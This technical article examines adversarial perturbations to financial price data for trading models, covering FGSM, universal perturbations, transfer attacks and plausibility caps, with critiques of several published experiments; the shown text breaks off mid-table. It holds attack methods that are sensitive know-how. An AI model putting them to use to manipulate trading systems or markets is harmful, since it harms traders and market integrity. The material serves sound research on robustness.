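# Plausibility constraints on adversarial changes to financial price data

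## Price data, adversarial changes and the checks they must pass

Adversarial changes to financial price data are small, deliberate alterations to the prices or orders that an automated trading model reads, chosen to make the model forecast wrongly or trade badly. The subject is part of adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs that mislead trained models. Its basic methods come from work on image classifiers between 2014 and 2016, and researchers applied them to markets mainly between 2020 and 2022, in experiments on small forecasting models. An attacker who could alter prices without limit could make almost any model fail, but the changes would be obvious to almost anyone. Researchers therefore impose a plausibility constraint, a rule that keeps the altered data within what an observer or a test would accept as normal.

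### Prices, price changes, returns and volatility

The table follows an invented stock for five minutes.

| Minute | Price | Price change | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.00 | | |
| 2 | $100.50 | +$0.50 | +0.50% |
| 3 | $100.20 | −$0.30 | −0.30% |
| 4 | $100.90 | +$0.70 | +0.70% |
| 5 | $100.60 | −$0.30 | −0.30% |

The price change, or delta, is the difference between one price and the previous one, in currency. The return is that change as a fraction of the previous price, so returns on a $10 stock and a $1,000 stock can be compared. Many models instead use the logarithm of the ratio of the two prices, which is nearly equal to the return when the move is small. Volatility (σ) is the standard deviation of returns over a stated interval, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average. The four returns above average 0.15%, and the stock's one-minute volatility over this stretch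 is 0.52%, far more than is usual for a large company's stock.

Altering one price affects two price changes. If someone raises the price at minute 3 by five cents, the change before it goes from −$0.30 to −$0.25 and the change after it from +$0.70 to +$0.65. Adding five cents to every price leaves all the price changes the same. A limit on how far each price may move therefore differs from a limit on price changes, but if no price moves by more than ε, no price change can move by more than 2ε.

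### From prices to trades

A forecasting model takes a fixed-length window of recent data and outputs a prediction. In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021) study an attack through a broker's data feed. They describe the usual arrangement, in which software prepares the market data, a forecasting unit called the alpha model predicts the price, and another unit turns the prediction into an order. Their models start from 25 one-minute records, each with the opening, high, low and closing price and the volume. The software groups the records into five-minute blocks, computes returns, standard deviations and trend slopes from the blocks, and adds the time of day, for 17 numbers in all. The models use these numbers to predict whether the price will rise or fall over the next five minutes, and they were right in 65.6% to 68.3% of test cases.

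Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, used data from the order book, the exchange's list of standing offers to buy and sell. Every hundredth of a second for a minute, they took the ten best prices on each side and averaged all twenty, weighting each by the number of shares on offer at that price. Their models took the resulting 6,000 numbers as input and predicted whether the average would go up, go down or stay about the same ten seconds later. Accuracy was between 34% and 37%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Even profitable models typically beat simple baselines by only a few percentage points.

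The trading rule can be as simple as buying when an indicator crosses a preset threshold in one direction, selling when it crosses another, and otherwise doing nothing. An attacker therefore only needs a forecasting error large enough to move the output across a threshold, and that error can be very small when the forecast is already close to one.

### The fast gradient sign method

A perturbation is a deliberate change that an attacker adds to a model's input to alter its output. The cap, written ε, is the largest perturbation the attacker allows, in a stated unit. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest way to spend a given cap, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

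x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

The loss measures how far the model's output is from the right answer. Its gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each input increases. To increase the loss, FGSM uses only the sign of each rate, adding ε to inputs where it is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative.

A simple model might compute a score from the first three prices in the table, s = −p₁ − p₂ + 2p₃, which compares the latest price with the two before it. The model predicts a rise when s is positive and a fall when s is negative. The prices 100.00, 100.50 and 100.20 give s = −0.10, so it predicts a fall. If a fall is the correct answer, the loss grows as s grows, and the loss gradient has the same signs as the weights (minus, minus, plus). Shifting each price by ε = $0.03 in the direction of its gradient sign gives 99.97, 100.47 and 100.23, which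 raises the score to +0.02 and changes the prediction to a rise.

No price has moved by more than 0.03%. The first price change is still +$0.50, because both of its prices fell by the same amount, and the second has gone from −$0.30 to −$0.24. The score moved by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.03 × 4 = 0.12, which is the largest change possible under this cap. Random changes of three cents are much less effective, since only one of the eight possible patterns of ups and downs flips the prediction, and the average effect of all eight on the score is zero.

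Goodfellow and colleagues generalize this arithmetic. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, the perturbation shifts its output by ε·m·n, so many tiny changes add up to a large one when the input is long. A window of 6,000 order-book values therefore allows a much larger shift than three prices, provided the weights do not shrink as the window grows. For logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation under the cap exactly. When they tested such a model on handwritten 3s and 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The cap was a quarter of the full range from white to black, which leaves a digit legible, but errors of that proportion would be unacceptable in a price series.

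The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual for a software library of attacks, states that a larger ε makes a wrong answer more likely and the perturbation easier for a person to detect.

Neural networks are only roughly linear, so the gradient at the original input can point in the wrong direction a short distance away. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) therefore applied FGSM repeatedly in small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping every value to within ε of the original. On 50,000 images, the one-step method halved a classifier's accuracy even at the smallest caps. The iterated method caused more errors with subtler changes, up to a cap of about 48 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, after which it stopped improving. Projected gradient descent, the variant most common in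 later work, starts from a random point within the cap and returns to the permitted region after every step. Iteration would not help on the three-price model, because one step already reaches the optimum.

### Attacks without the model or the future

Computing a gradient requires the model's internal weights, and an attack with access to them is called a white-box attack. Trading firms keep their models secret, so a more realistic attacker trains a substitute on similar data, computes the perturbation on the substitute and applies it to the real target. This is called a transfer attack, and it can work because models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao et al., 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes an experiment on bitcoin trading agents in which the substitutes had learned by imitating the target. Perturbations computed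 on the substitutes also reduced the target's performance. The damage to the agents' net worth often did not show up in their total reward, which an operator might be monitoring.

Not knowing the future is a larger obstacle for the attacker than secrecy. FGSM needs the whole window to compute a change, but by the time the window is complete, the model has already received most of it. Goldblum and colleagues point out that an attack optimised over a finished window uses data from the end of the window to choose changes at the beginning. The attacker also lacks the correct label, because nobody yet knows whether the price will rise.

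Both studies therefore turned to universal perturbations, fixed patterns that an attacker computes in advance and adds to many inputs. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) had defined them for images. The pattern v must stay within a size cap and change the model's answer on at least a chosen share of inputs. The paper's algorithm goes through a set of sample images. Whenever v does not yet fool the model on an image, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would, adds it to v, and shrinks v back under the cap. With a cap of 10 on the pixel scale, the patterns changed the labels of 78% to 94% of images the algorithm had never seen, depending on the network. A pattern computed on one network, VGG-19, also changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five.

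The idea fits prices less well than photographs. A feed delivers each price once, but that price appears at a different position each time the sliding window moves. A pattern fixed by position therefore matches exactly only the windows that begin where the pattern begins.

The fooling rate is the share of inputs on which the model gives the answer the attacker wants, but studies count it differently. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count any change of label. Nehemya and colleagues count every input that ends with the target label, including those that had it before the attack, so a perturbation with no effect would score about 50% on their balanced two-class test. Goldblum and colleagues count only inputs from outside the target class that the model had classified correctly. A 40% rate under Goldblum and colleagues' definition can therefore be a stronger result than a 60% rate under Nehemya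 and colleagues' definition.

### The general problem

In general form, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

maximise: loss of the model on x + δ
subject to: size of δ ≤ ε, and x + δ passes every check in the set Π

An attacker who wants one particular answer minimises the loss measured against that answer. The size of the price changes can mean the largest change to any single price, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, or something outside the data, such as the capital an attacker's orders would need.

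Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) set out the second condition in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, a paper on malicious software, where the attacker has to produce a working program and not just a list of numbers. They define plausibility as a set of tests, usually manual, each of which an altered object passes or fails. They also require that the attacker be able to make the change, that the change preserve the object's function, and that it survive any cleaning of the data before the model reads it. The first and last of these three requirements apply easily to markets. A trader can add orders to the book but cannot delete other people's, and averaging prices over five minutes can remove a pattern that lasts one minute. Preserving function has no obvious counterpart, though the nearest may be that a record has to remain possible, with the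 high no lower than the low.

A size cap cannot replace a set of checks, because the effect of a capped change depends on how volatile the series is. Suppose an attacker alternately raises and lowers successive prices by 0.03%. Every price stays within a cap of 0.03%, but each return shifts by about 0.06%. If the pattern is unrelated to the genuine returns, measured volatility would rise by less than 1% in the volatile series of the table, where σ is 0.52%. If σ were 0.02%, it would more than triple. A cap therefore only approximates what the checks will allow, and its accuracy can change from one hour of the trading day to the next.

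### How prices differ from images

Adversarial changes to images are usually judged by eye. A person can look at the altered photograph, still see a washing machine, and know that the classifier is wrong. Price forecasts can't be checked this way because the right answer is only known later. A model that is right 35% or even 67% of the time also makes many wrong forecasts without being attacked, so a single bad forecast is not evidence of an attack. Goldblum and colleagues tested whether models trained on such noisy data learn to ignore small changes. They found that random orders barely affected most of their models, while optimised ones did serious harm.

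Normal behaviour also varies. A one-minute return that is routine on a day of heavy selling can be unusual on a quiet afternoon. A detector, meaning any rule or model that labels data as normal or suspicious, must allow for this variation or it will have a high false-alarm rate (the share of genuine data it labels as suspicious). Genuine feeds also contain errors. Nehemya and colleagues list software bugs and mistaken transaction requests among the causes, and note that some trading systems filter out abnormal values for this reason. These filters make large perturbations harder to deliver, but a small one can be mistaken for a routine error.

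Changes to stock prices are much harder to hide than changes to images, because thousands of parties receive the same price, while a photograph in front of a camera may be the only copy. Anyone with a second copy of the price series can subtract one from the other and see any mismatch, however natural the altered series looks.

### Two attack routes and the observers on each

The importance of that second copy depends on how the attacker changes the data. In a feed attack, the attacker alters the data the victim receives but leaves the market unchanged. An intruder might intercept the connection between a broker and one trading system, which affects one trader. A dishonest broker, or an intruder in an honest broker's systems, might instead alter the data the broker sends out, which affects everyone who relies on it. The attacker can write any number into the data, even a price better than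 the best available trade or worse than the worst, but the altered data will then differ from every untouched copy.

In an order-based attack, the attacker changes market data by placing real orders, which the exchange publishes to everybody. All copies of the data agree, so comparing them does not expose the attack. But the attacker loses most of the freedom to choose numbers. Orders come in whole shares, require capital, may execute at a loss, and stay in the book after they have served the attacker's purpose. They can also be illegal. Spoofing, which means placing orders to fake supply or demand, often intending to cancel them, has been unlawful in the United States since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

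The trader's own filter is the first check on either route, and it is usually crude because high-frequency trading leaves little time for computation. A trader can add a trained detector, but it may not work well. In *Targeted Manipulation* (2025), a neural network trained to tell altered series from real ones was right 52% of the time for one attack and 56% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. A person may look at a chart, but not within the milliseconds in which a fast system trades. Checking prices against a second data source works only against feed attacks, and Nehemya and colleagues add that paying several brokers is expensive and that clock differences between them cause mismatches even when there is no attack. Exchanges and regulators have more time. A regulator can collect records from many brokers after the event and run slower tests on them, and an exchange can examine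 the orders themselves, including cancelled ones.

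## Limits taken from past price changes

A stock's price history is the most obvious guide to which price movements an observer would accept. If a price usually moves by about four dollars a day, a change of four dollars should not stand out. In *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models*, Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues (2022) used this reasoning to design two attacks, one capped at the average daily price change and the other at two standard deviations.

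### The experiment on Google's share price

Gallagher and colleagues used daily prices of Google stock from 2006 to 2018. They trained their model on the years up to 2014 and attacked it on the rest. The model's only input was a 30-day window of daily price changes. From this, it predicted whether the price would be higher or lower 14 days later and output "buy" or "sell".

The model was a one-dimensional convolutional network, which slides short filters, here three days long, along a series to pick out local patterns. The layer sizes in the paper imply about 22,000 weights, which is very small by current standards.

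The researchers first used FGSM, raising ε from 0 to the mean daily price change, $4.54, in steps of 10% of that mean. They stopped there because a human observer might recognise a larger ε as an abnormal price movement. At this maximum, the perturbation changes each entry by as much as the price moves on an average day.

The loss rose from 4.95 without an attack to 18.72 at the full cap. Accuracy, precision and recall also fell sharply, as did the profit in a simulation that traded on the model's answers. Because accuracy can flatter a model that always answers "buy" on a rising stock, the researchers also used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

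MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correct "buy" and "sell" answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones. An MCC of 1 means every answer was right, 0 means the answers were no better than chance, and −1 means every answer was wrong. The MCC fell as ε grew.

The MCC and the simulated profit are better measures of the damage than the loss. The loss was binary cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. A model that always answers 50% has a loss of 0.69. If the published figures are averages per forecast, as is usual, the network's loss of 4.95 before the attack was already much worse than that. A loss of 4.95 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of 0.7%. A few very confident mistakes probably dominated the average, so the rise to 18.72 may reflect greater confidence in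 wrong answers as well as more wrong answers.

Chance in training also affects the loss. When the researchers retrained the network from new random weights for another experiment, its loss without an attack was 2.65. The attack's effect is far larger than this difference, but the researchers did not compare FGSM with random changes of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from choosing the signs well. In a side experiment on the model's own training data, where its predictions were much better, the attack caused more than twice the losses. They concluded that a more finely tuned model could be more vulnerable.

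This was a white-box attack, which the researchers justify by pointing to malicious employees and data theft. It also used the correct answers, which depend on prices 14 days in the future.

Finally, the researchers attacked each window separately. Each day appears in up to 30 successive windows, and the attack could raise that day's price change by $4.54 in one window and lower it by $4.54 in the next. A trader who had saved yesterday's window could compare it with today's and see a $9.08 difference in the price change for the same day. Capping the size of the perturbation does not prevent such inconsistencies between windows.

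### Changing a single day

Gallagher and colleagues adapted their second attack, the single-value attack, from one that changes only one pixel of an image. It makes 30 copies of a window, each with a different entry altered, runs them through the model and keeps the copy with the highest loss.

The cap here was two standard deviations of the daily price change, or $10.42. Because the attack could alter only one entry, the researchers wanted a cap larger than the mean to give it more impact. They argued that a movement this large would still be within the historical range and look normal to a human observer, but they did not test this on people. The attack reduced the MCC by half as much as FGSM did and had about half the effect on simulated profit.

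How efficient the single-value attack is depends on how the perturbation is measured. FGSM moved 30 entries by $4.54 each, or $136 in total, about 13 times the single-value attack's $10.42. Measured as the square root of the summed squares, FGSM's perturbation is $24.90 and the single-value attack's is still $10.42, a ratio of only 2.4. By that measure, the single-value attack got about half the effect of FGSM from a little under half the perturbation. It also leaves 29 days unchanged, which matters for joint tests over many altered points.

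Both caps limit the alteration, not the resulting price change. If the price really rose by $8 and the attack adds $10.42, the altered data show a rise of $18.42. An alteration within the historical range can therefore produce a price change well outside it. To rule this out, an attacker would have to cap the altered price change, which would leave the least room for alteration on days when the price had already moved a long way.

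The paper's third attack flips "buy" and "sell" labels in the training data, so it changes no price and escapes every price cap.

### Prices or price changes

Gallagher and colleagues do not make clear whether ε applies to prices or to price changes, and the two readings have very different consequences. Their formula adds the perturbation to the model's input, which consists of price changes, but they describe ε as the amount by which the stock's price would move.

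If ε applies to price changes, the alterations accumulate. After thirty shifts of +$4.54, the price calculated from the altered changes would be about $136 above the real price at the end of the window. With randomly chosen signs, the gap would typically be about $25, and it would disappear only if the upward and downward shifts balanced exactly. A trader who had both the prices and the price changes could add up the changes and see that they did not lead to the current price.

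If ε applies to prices, each price can be wrong by at most $4.54, but shifting neighbouring prices in opposite directions can alter the change between them by up to 2ε, or $9.08. A real rise of $1 could appear as a rise of $10.08 or a fall of $8.08.

The choice between capping prices and capping price changes also affects how strong the attack is. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of the 30 price changes by the same weight w and adds the results. With a cap of ε on each price change, an attacker can shift this score by up to 30·ε·w. With the same cap on each price, the attacker can shift it by only 2·ε·w, because the sum of the changes is just the last price minus the first. If the weights instead alternate between +w and −w, the cap on prices allows the larger shift, 60·ε·w compared with 30·ε·w. The real network is not linear, but the strength of an attack with a given ε could still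 depend on which quantity is capped.

The single-value attack would also look different depending on whether it alters a price change or a price. If it alters one price change by $10.42, every later price in the window moves by the same amount, which resembles an ordinary jump. If it alters one price by $10.42, it creates a one-day spike, because the change into that day moves by $10.42 in one direction and the change out of it moves by $10.42 in the other. The spike looks like a mistyped price, and a simple data filter is likely to catch it.

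Two papers from 2025 are clearer about this. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, ε applies to inputs after normalisation has put them on a common scale. An optional step then moves the altered values back within limits set in the original units. *Targeted Manipulation* perturbs prices and recalculates the returns and moving averages from them at each step of the attack, so the model's inputs remain consistent with one another.

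### Checking the published figures

The "mean delta" of $4.54 must be an average of absolute changes, with falls counted as positive. If falls were counted as negative, the stock would have gained more than $13,000 over roughly 3,000 trading days.

The standard deviation is half of $10.42, or $5.21, so the mean absolute change is 0.87 times the standard deviation. For a normal distribution centred on zero, this ratio is √(2/π), or about 0.80. Price changes usually have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than under a normal distribution. Heavy tails lower the ratio because the standard deviation is calculated from squared changes, which gives the largest changes more weight. A ratio of 0.87 would be typical of a stock whose price changes always fell between −$9 and +$9, with every value in that range equally likely.

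Real stock returns do not follow a normal distribution. *Targeted Manipulation* reports a standard deviation of 1.63% and a kurtosis of 5.74 for samples of one stock's daily log returns. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and it equals 3 for a normal distribution. The middle half of the returns covered a range of 1.82 percentage points, compared with 2.20 for a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. On most days the price moved less than the standard deviation suggests, and on a few days it moved much more.

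Gallagher and colleagues most likely calculated the standard deviation from absolute changes as well. This is inferred from the published figures, as they do not report it. If so, the root mean square of the changes is √(4.54² + 5.21²), or about $6.90. Because the average daily gain is small, this is also roughly the standard deviation of the signed changes. The ratio then falls to 0.66, which is consistent with heavy tails.

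The single-value cap would then be about 1.5 standard deviations instead of two, and a two-deviation cap would be nearly $14. The attack would have been under a tighter limit than its description suggests. Alternatively, the two figures may come from different parts of the data.

### One dollar figure for twelve years

Google's share price rose several-fold during the period, so a fixed dollar cap allowed a larger percentage change when the price was low than when it was high. A cap of $4.54 is 2.3% of a $200 price but only 0.45% of a $1,000 price. If daily volatility were 1.6% at both prices, the cap would equal 1.4 standard deviations at $200 and 0.3 at $1,000.

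The researchers calculated the mean across the whole dataset but attacked only the later years, when the price was higher. The average daily change in those years was probably more than $4.54, which would make the cap tighter than "the mean daily change" suggests. The same attack on the earliest years would have been much easier to notice. An attacker working in 2015 also couldn't have calculated an average that included 2016 and 2017.

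The rising price may also have affected the model. The network learned from dollar changes at lower prices and then received larger ones. Larger inputs tend to produce more extreme outputs, which might explain why the network made wrong predictions with such high confidence before the attack.

Volatility also changes, even when the price level does not. Large price changes tend to follow large ones and small changes tend to follow small ones, a pattern known as volatility clustering. An average over many years combines calm and turbulent periods, so it is too large for the calm ones and smaller than it needs to be for the turbulent ones. Zeng and colleagues, whose 2026 survey uses this experiment as its example of FGSM on price series, describe ε as calibrated to typical daily volatility. That is generous for a single dollar figure covering twelve years. (The survey also credits the single-value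 attack to a different group, although Gallagher and colleagues present it as their own.)

### Four caps on the same series

An invented stock that trades near $100, so that a dollar is about 1%, shows how much depends on the choice of statistic. These are its price changes over 20 days, in dollars:

+0.4, −0.3, +0.2, −0.5, +0.3, −0.2, +0.5, −0.4, +0.3, −0.3, +2.0, −5.0, +3.5, −1.5, +1.0, −0.6, +0.4, −0.2, +0.5, −0.1

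Days 11 to 15 are turbulent and the other 15 days are calm. The table gives four caps for this series. A 90% quantile is the value that 90% of the absolute changes do not exceed. The rolling cap is twice the standard deviation of the previous five changes, so it is first available on day 6. The last column shows what each cap would be if the price had fallen $10 on day 12 instead of $5.

| Rule | Cap | Genuine changes above the cap | Cap with a $10 fall |
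|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute change | $0.91 | 5 of 20 | $1.16 |
| Two standard deviations | $3.13 | 2 of 20 | $5.03 |
| 90% quantile of absolute changes | $2.00 | 2 of 20 | $2.00 |
| Two rolling standard deviations | $0.68 to $6.67 | 2 of 15 | $0.68 to $10.70 |

The mean, which appears to be the most cautious of the three fixed caps, is larger than any change on the 15 calm days, when the price never moved by more than $0.60. Five turbulent days raised it to more than twice the median change of $0.40. An attacker who used the mean as a cap on a calm day could produce the biggest price change in two weeks.

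A cap of two standard deviations is much looser, at more than five times the largest calm-day change. It is also very sensitive to extremes. Doubling the fall on day 12 raises this cap by 61%, compared with 27% for the mean. When price changes have heavy tails, a single crash in the price history can therefore allow much larger perturbations years later.

The quantile stays the same, because it depends on how many price changes are larger than it, not on how large they are. A defender can also use it to choose a false-alarm rate, since a detector that labels every change above the 90% quantile as suspicious has a false-alarm rate of 10% on the data used to set the quantile. But the quantile still combines calm and turbulent days, and at $2.00 it is more than three times the largest calm-day change.

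Only the rolling cap adapts to current conditions, and it adapts late. It is $0.79 on day 11, when the price jumps by $2.00, and $6.67 on day 16, when the turbulence is over and the price falls by $0.60. By day 21 it is back to $0.91. For a few days after a turbulent period, an attacker following this rule could make changes that no longer look normal. A longer window would give a steadier cap but prolong this problem, while a shorter one would adapt faster but depend heavily on one or two days.

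### Caps that depend on the input

In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recalculated the cap for every input window. They tested six time-series foundation models, which are large networks trained on data from many fields so that they can forecast a new series without further training. The eight datasets covered subjects such as electricity use, weather, traffic and sales, but not stock prices.

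Their constraint limits the share of time steps the attacker may alter and caps the size of each alteration at ε times the variance of the input window. Gallagher and colleagues' attacks fit the same scheme. FGSM alters every entry by a small amount, while the single-value attack alters one-thirtieth of them by a larger amount.

The variance is an odd choice for prices because its unit is squared dollars. Suppose a stock rises steadily by $1 a day, from $100 to $227, over 128 days, the window length in most of the experiments. The variance of its price is about 1,365, so even at the lowest setting, ε = 0.25, the formula would permit changes of $341. The formula is more sensible if the data have been rescaled to a variance near one. Using the standard deviation would fix the units but, in this example, still permit changes of about $9, nine times the daily movement. When a series has a trend,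 the spread of prices over the whole window is a poor measure of the normal daily movement.

The attacks affected some models much more than others. Averaged over several caps and shares of altered steps, projected gradient descent raised the forecasting error of the model TimesFM to as much as 50 times its original level on one dataset. The error of the model UniTS never rose above about two and a half times its original level. Larger versions of a model were generally more vulnerable to gradient-based attacks, though TimesFM was an exception.

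Zhang and colleagues also found that the time steps with the largest gradients were usually near the end of the window, just before the forecast begins. If trading models behave the same way, a single-value attack would often change one of the most recent prices, which a trader is most likely to remember or to have checked elsewhere.

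## Limits set as a share of the price

A fixed cap of one dollar allows a 5% change in the price of a $20 stock but only a 0.05% change in the price of a $2,000 stock. A one-dollar move would be large for a whole day on the $20 stock and routine within a minute on the $2,000 stock. A stock split can also change the cap's relative size for a single stock. When a company splits each share into two, the share price halves overnight although the company is worth the same, so the cap doubles relative to the price.

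A cap set as a share of the price avoids both difficulties, but it does not account for volatility, which can differ greatly between two stocks with the same price.

### A price-normalised norm

Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, measured the size of a perturbation to a series of n prices as

‖δ‖ₓ = √( (δ₁/x₁)² + (δ₂/x₂)² + … + (δₙ/xₙ)² )

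Here xᵢ is the genuine price on day i and δᵢ is the amount the attacker adds to it. The researchers argue that a share of stock is an arbitrary unit, so the measure should not depend on the scale of the prices. If every price and alteration doubles, the ratios and the norm stay the same.

A cap on this norm limits the perturbation as a whole, and the attacker can distribute it in many ways. With ε = 0.016, the attacker can change one price by 1.6%, ten prices by 0.51% each, 100 prices by 0.16% each, or all 241 prices in the model's input by about 0.10% each.

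A change concentrated in a few prices can look implausible even when its norm is small. With ε = 0.1, the attacker could change every price by 0.64% or a single price by 10%. A stock with an annual volatility of 20% has a daily volatility of about 1.3%, so the 10% change would create a one-day spike of about eight standard deviations. Ruling this out requires a separate cap on the change to each price.

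The researchers also required every altered price to remain positive, because a share cannot trade below zero. Any cap ε below 1 already ensures this, since no price can fall by more than that fraction. With ε = 0.016, each altered price is at least 98.4% of the original. The positivity rule can matter only during the search, when a trial perturbation may exceed the cap.

### The experiment on stocks from the 1990s

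Dang-Nhu and colleagues used daily prices of S&P 500 companies from 1990 to 2000, a period in which earlier research had found exceptionally high trading returns. They trained on three years at a time and tested on the fourth, which gave eight test years from 1993 to 2000. The model used 241 consecutive prices to forecast the next ten.

The model is a recurrent network, which processes a series step by step, with a single layer of 25 units. For each future day, it predicts the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, draws a random value from it, and uses that value as input for the next day. Ten draws make one simulated path, and the forecast is an average over many paths. About 10,000 paths gave the best forecasts.

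The random draws complicate the attack, because the attacker needs the gradient of an average over simulated paths. The more effective of the two methods the researchers tested writes each draw as

yᵢ = μᵢ + ηᵢ · σᵢ

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the model's mean and standard deviation for that day and ηᵢ is a standard normal random number. With the values of η held fixed, each path is a smooth function of the input prices, so the attacker can calculate a gradient for each path and average the results. The other method uses only the change in each path's probability, which gives a noisier estimate. At ε = 0.1, the smoother method succeeded in 16% more cases. A success rate measured under a given cap is therefore only a minimum, because a better search could find a more damaging perturbation of the same size.

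In one test, the model labelled a stock "buy" if its predicted ten-day return was clearly above the average for all stocks, "sell" if it was clearly below, and "uncertain" otherwise. The attack tried to change "buy" and "uncertain" labels to "sell", and then "sell" and "uncertain" labels to "buy". Some attempts succeeded from about ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.1, about 80% succeeded when the model also received a condition on the price ten days ahead. The researchers report very similar rates without that condition.

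In another test, the target was a trading strategy that buys the stocks with the highest predicted returns and sells short those with the lowest. With ten stocks on each side, the strategy gained an average of 0.96% over ten days without an attack. A perturbation of ε = 0.016 was enough to turn the gain into a loss.

The trading result depends on information that a real attacker would not have. The researchers set the target for each forecast by reversing the stock's actual return over the next ten days around the average, so that the best and worst stocks would swap places. An attacker who knows which stocks will fall can steer the strategy into the worst trades, so some of the loss probably came from this foresight. The attack on the labels used future returns only to set the average that separates "buy" from "sell".

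The researchers also assumed access to the model's weights in both tests. They present the scenario as someone buying and selling shares to move the price, but they altered the numbers directly and did not estimate what the trades would cost.

### A fixed pattern for one-minute prices

Nehemya and colleagues computed their perturbation in advance, so they did not need to know the future. They used one-minute records of S&P 500 stocks from 11 September 2017 to 16 February 2018, and trained three small networks on the data up to 1 January. One was a plain network with five hidden layers, one was convolutional and one was recurrent. All three took the same 17 inputs from each 25-minute window.

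The attack searches for a universal perturbation that satisfies two thresholds. In this paper, δ is the minimum fooling rate, the share of windows that must end up with the target label, and not the perturbation itself. The other threshold, ε, caps the size of the perturbation, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared changes.

The search follows the algorithm that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues devised for images, but it checks sample windows in batches. It uses an iterated form of FGSM to find the smallest addition to the pattern that would raise a batch's fooling rate to δ. The search succeeds when the pattern reaches that rate on the whole sample. If it fails after a set number of rounds, the attacker must accept a lower fooling rate or a larger perturbation.

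The researchers computed the patterns from 120 windows recorded from 2 to 4 January 2018. Every pattern was meant to make the model predict a rise. The windows included equal numbers of rises and falls, so that a pattern would not disturb windows the model already labelled correctly as rises. The researchers tested the patterns on the next six weeks, sampling 100 rises and 100 falls from each week.

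For five stocks (Google, Amazon, BlackRock, IBM and Apple), the average fooling rate was above 92%. Random changes of the same size moved the rate by no more than two percentage points from its value on unaltered data.

### How to read the fooling rates

Random noise did affect the models, although the targeted fooling rate hardly shows it. If noise changes as many predictions from "rise" to "fall" as from "fall" to "rise", the share of "rise" predictions stays the same. The researchers also report an untargeted fooling rate, which they define as the share of inputs the model misclassified. For noise, it was 16% to 18% in a later test on 15 stocks. But the models were already wrong about a third of the time on unaltered data, so the figure more likely counts predictions that changed. If so, tiny amounts of noise reversed about one prediction in six.

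Many forecasts must then have been close to the dividing line between a rise and a fall, and ordinary errors in a price feed could have reversed them too. The optimised patterns changed 40% to 44% of predictions. "Rise" predictions increased by a similar amount, from about half to around 90%, which suggests that nearly all the changes were in the attacker's chosen direction.

The attack does more to control the models' predictions than to increase their errors. In one group of stocks, the models predicted a rise 91.35% of the time under attack. On a test with equal numbers of rises and falls, their accuracy must then have been between 41% and 59%, down from about 67% before the attack. A model that always predicts a rise is right half the time on such a test, but the attacker knows in advance what it will predict.

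### The actual size of the "0.02%" perturbation

Nehemya and colleagues describe their perturbations as 0.02% of the stock price, measured as the average percentage change in the closing price. They also compared three groups of five randomly chosen stocks. In the table, the share of the price is the average change divided by the average price.

| Price group | Average price | Average change | Share of price | Fooling rate | Untargeted rate for noise |
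|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $900 and over | $1,100 | $0.266 | 0.024% | 91.35% | 15.64% |
| $400 to $650 | $545 | $0.152 | 0.028% | 89.55% | 15.96% |
| $100 to $200 | $141 | $0.036 | 0.026% | 93.93% | 18.08% |

The perturbations were therefore about 0.024% to 0.028% of the price, or 20% to 40% larger than the rounded figure. They are still very small, but the difference matters when comparing the attack with others at the same nominal cap.

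The researchers conclude that low-priced stocks are the safer target for an attacker. The evidence is weak, because each group contained only five stocks and the fooling rate did not fall steadily as the price rose. The middle-priced group had the largest relative perturbation and the lowest fooling rate. Noise also changed more predictions in the low-priced group than in the others, so those stocks may have been more sensitive to changes of any kind. Lower volatility could explain this, but the paper does not report volatility for each group.

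The price in a single minute can also change by more than the average. The algorithm caps the total size of the changes, measured as the square root of their summed squares, rather than their average percentage. For the $141 stock, an average change of 3.6 cents over 25 closing prices requires a total size of at least 18 cents. A cap that allows this would also allow a change of 18 cents, or 0.13% of the price, in a single minute.

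### Transfer between models

To test a less informed attacker, Nehemya and colleagues computed a pattern on each network and applied it to the other two. The target's architecture made almost no difference to fooling rates, which ranged from 94.25% to 95.04% for IBM and from 93.16% to 94.62% for Apple.

However, the three networks shared the code that prepares the data, used the same 17 inputs and learned from the same prices. The researchers suggest that the shared processing explains the high rates. The result is relevant to traders who copy the same open-source software, but it is little evidence about a target that uses longer windows or calculates different inputs. The researchers also did not test whether a pattern computed for IBM would work on Apple.

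### From a share of the price to volatility

Whether a perturbation of 0.025% is small depends on how much the price normally moves in a minute. If returns are independent, volatility grows with the square root of time. Assuming 252 trading days of 390 minutes, a year has 98,280 trading minutes, and the conversion is

one-minute volatility = annual volatility / √98,280

For a stock with an annual volatility of 20%, this gives 20% / 313, or about 0.064%. A change of 0.025% is then about 0.4 standard deviations. The table shows the same change at other levels of volatility.

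| Annual volatility | One-minute volatility (σ) | A 0.025% change in units of σ |
|---|---|---|
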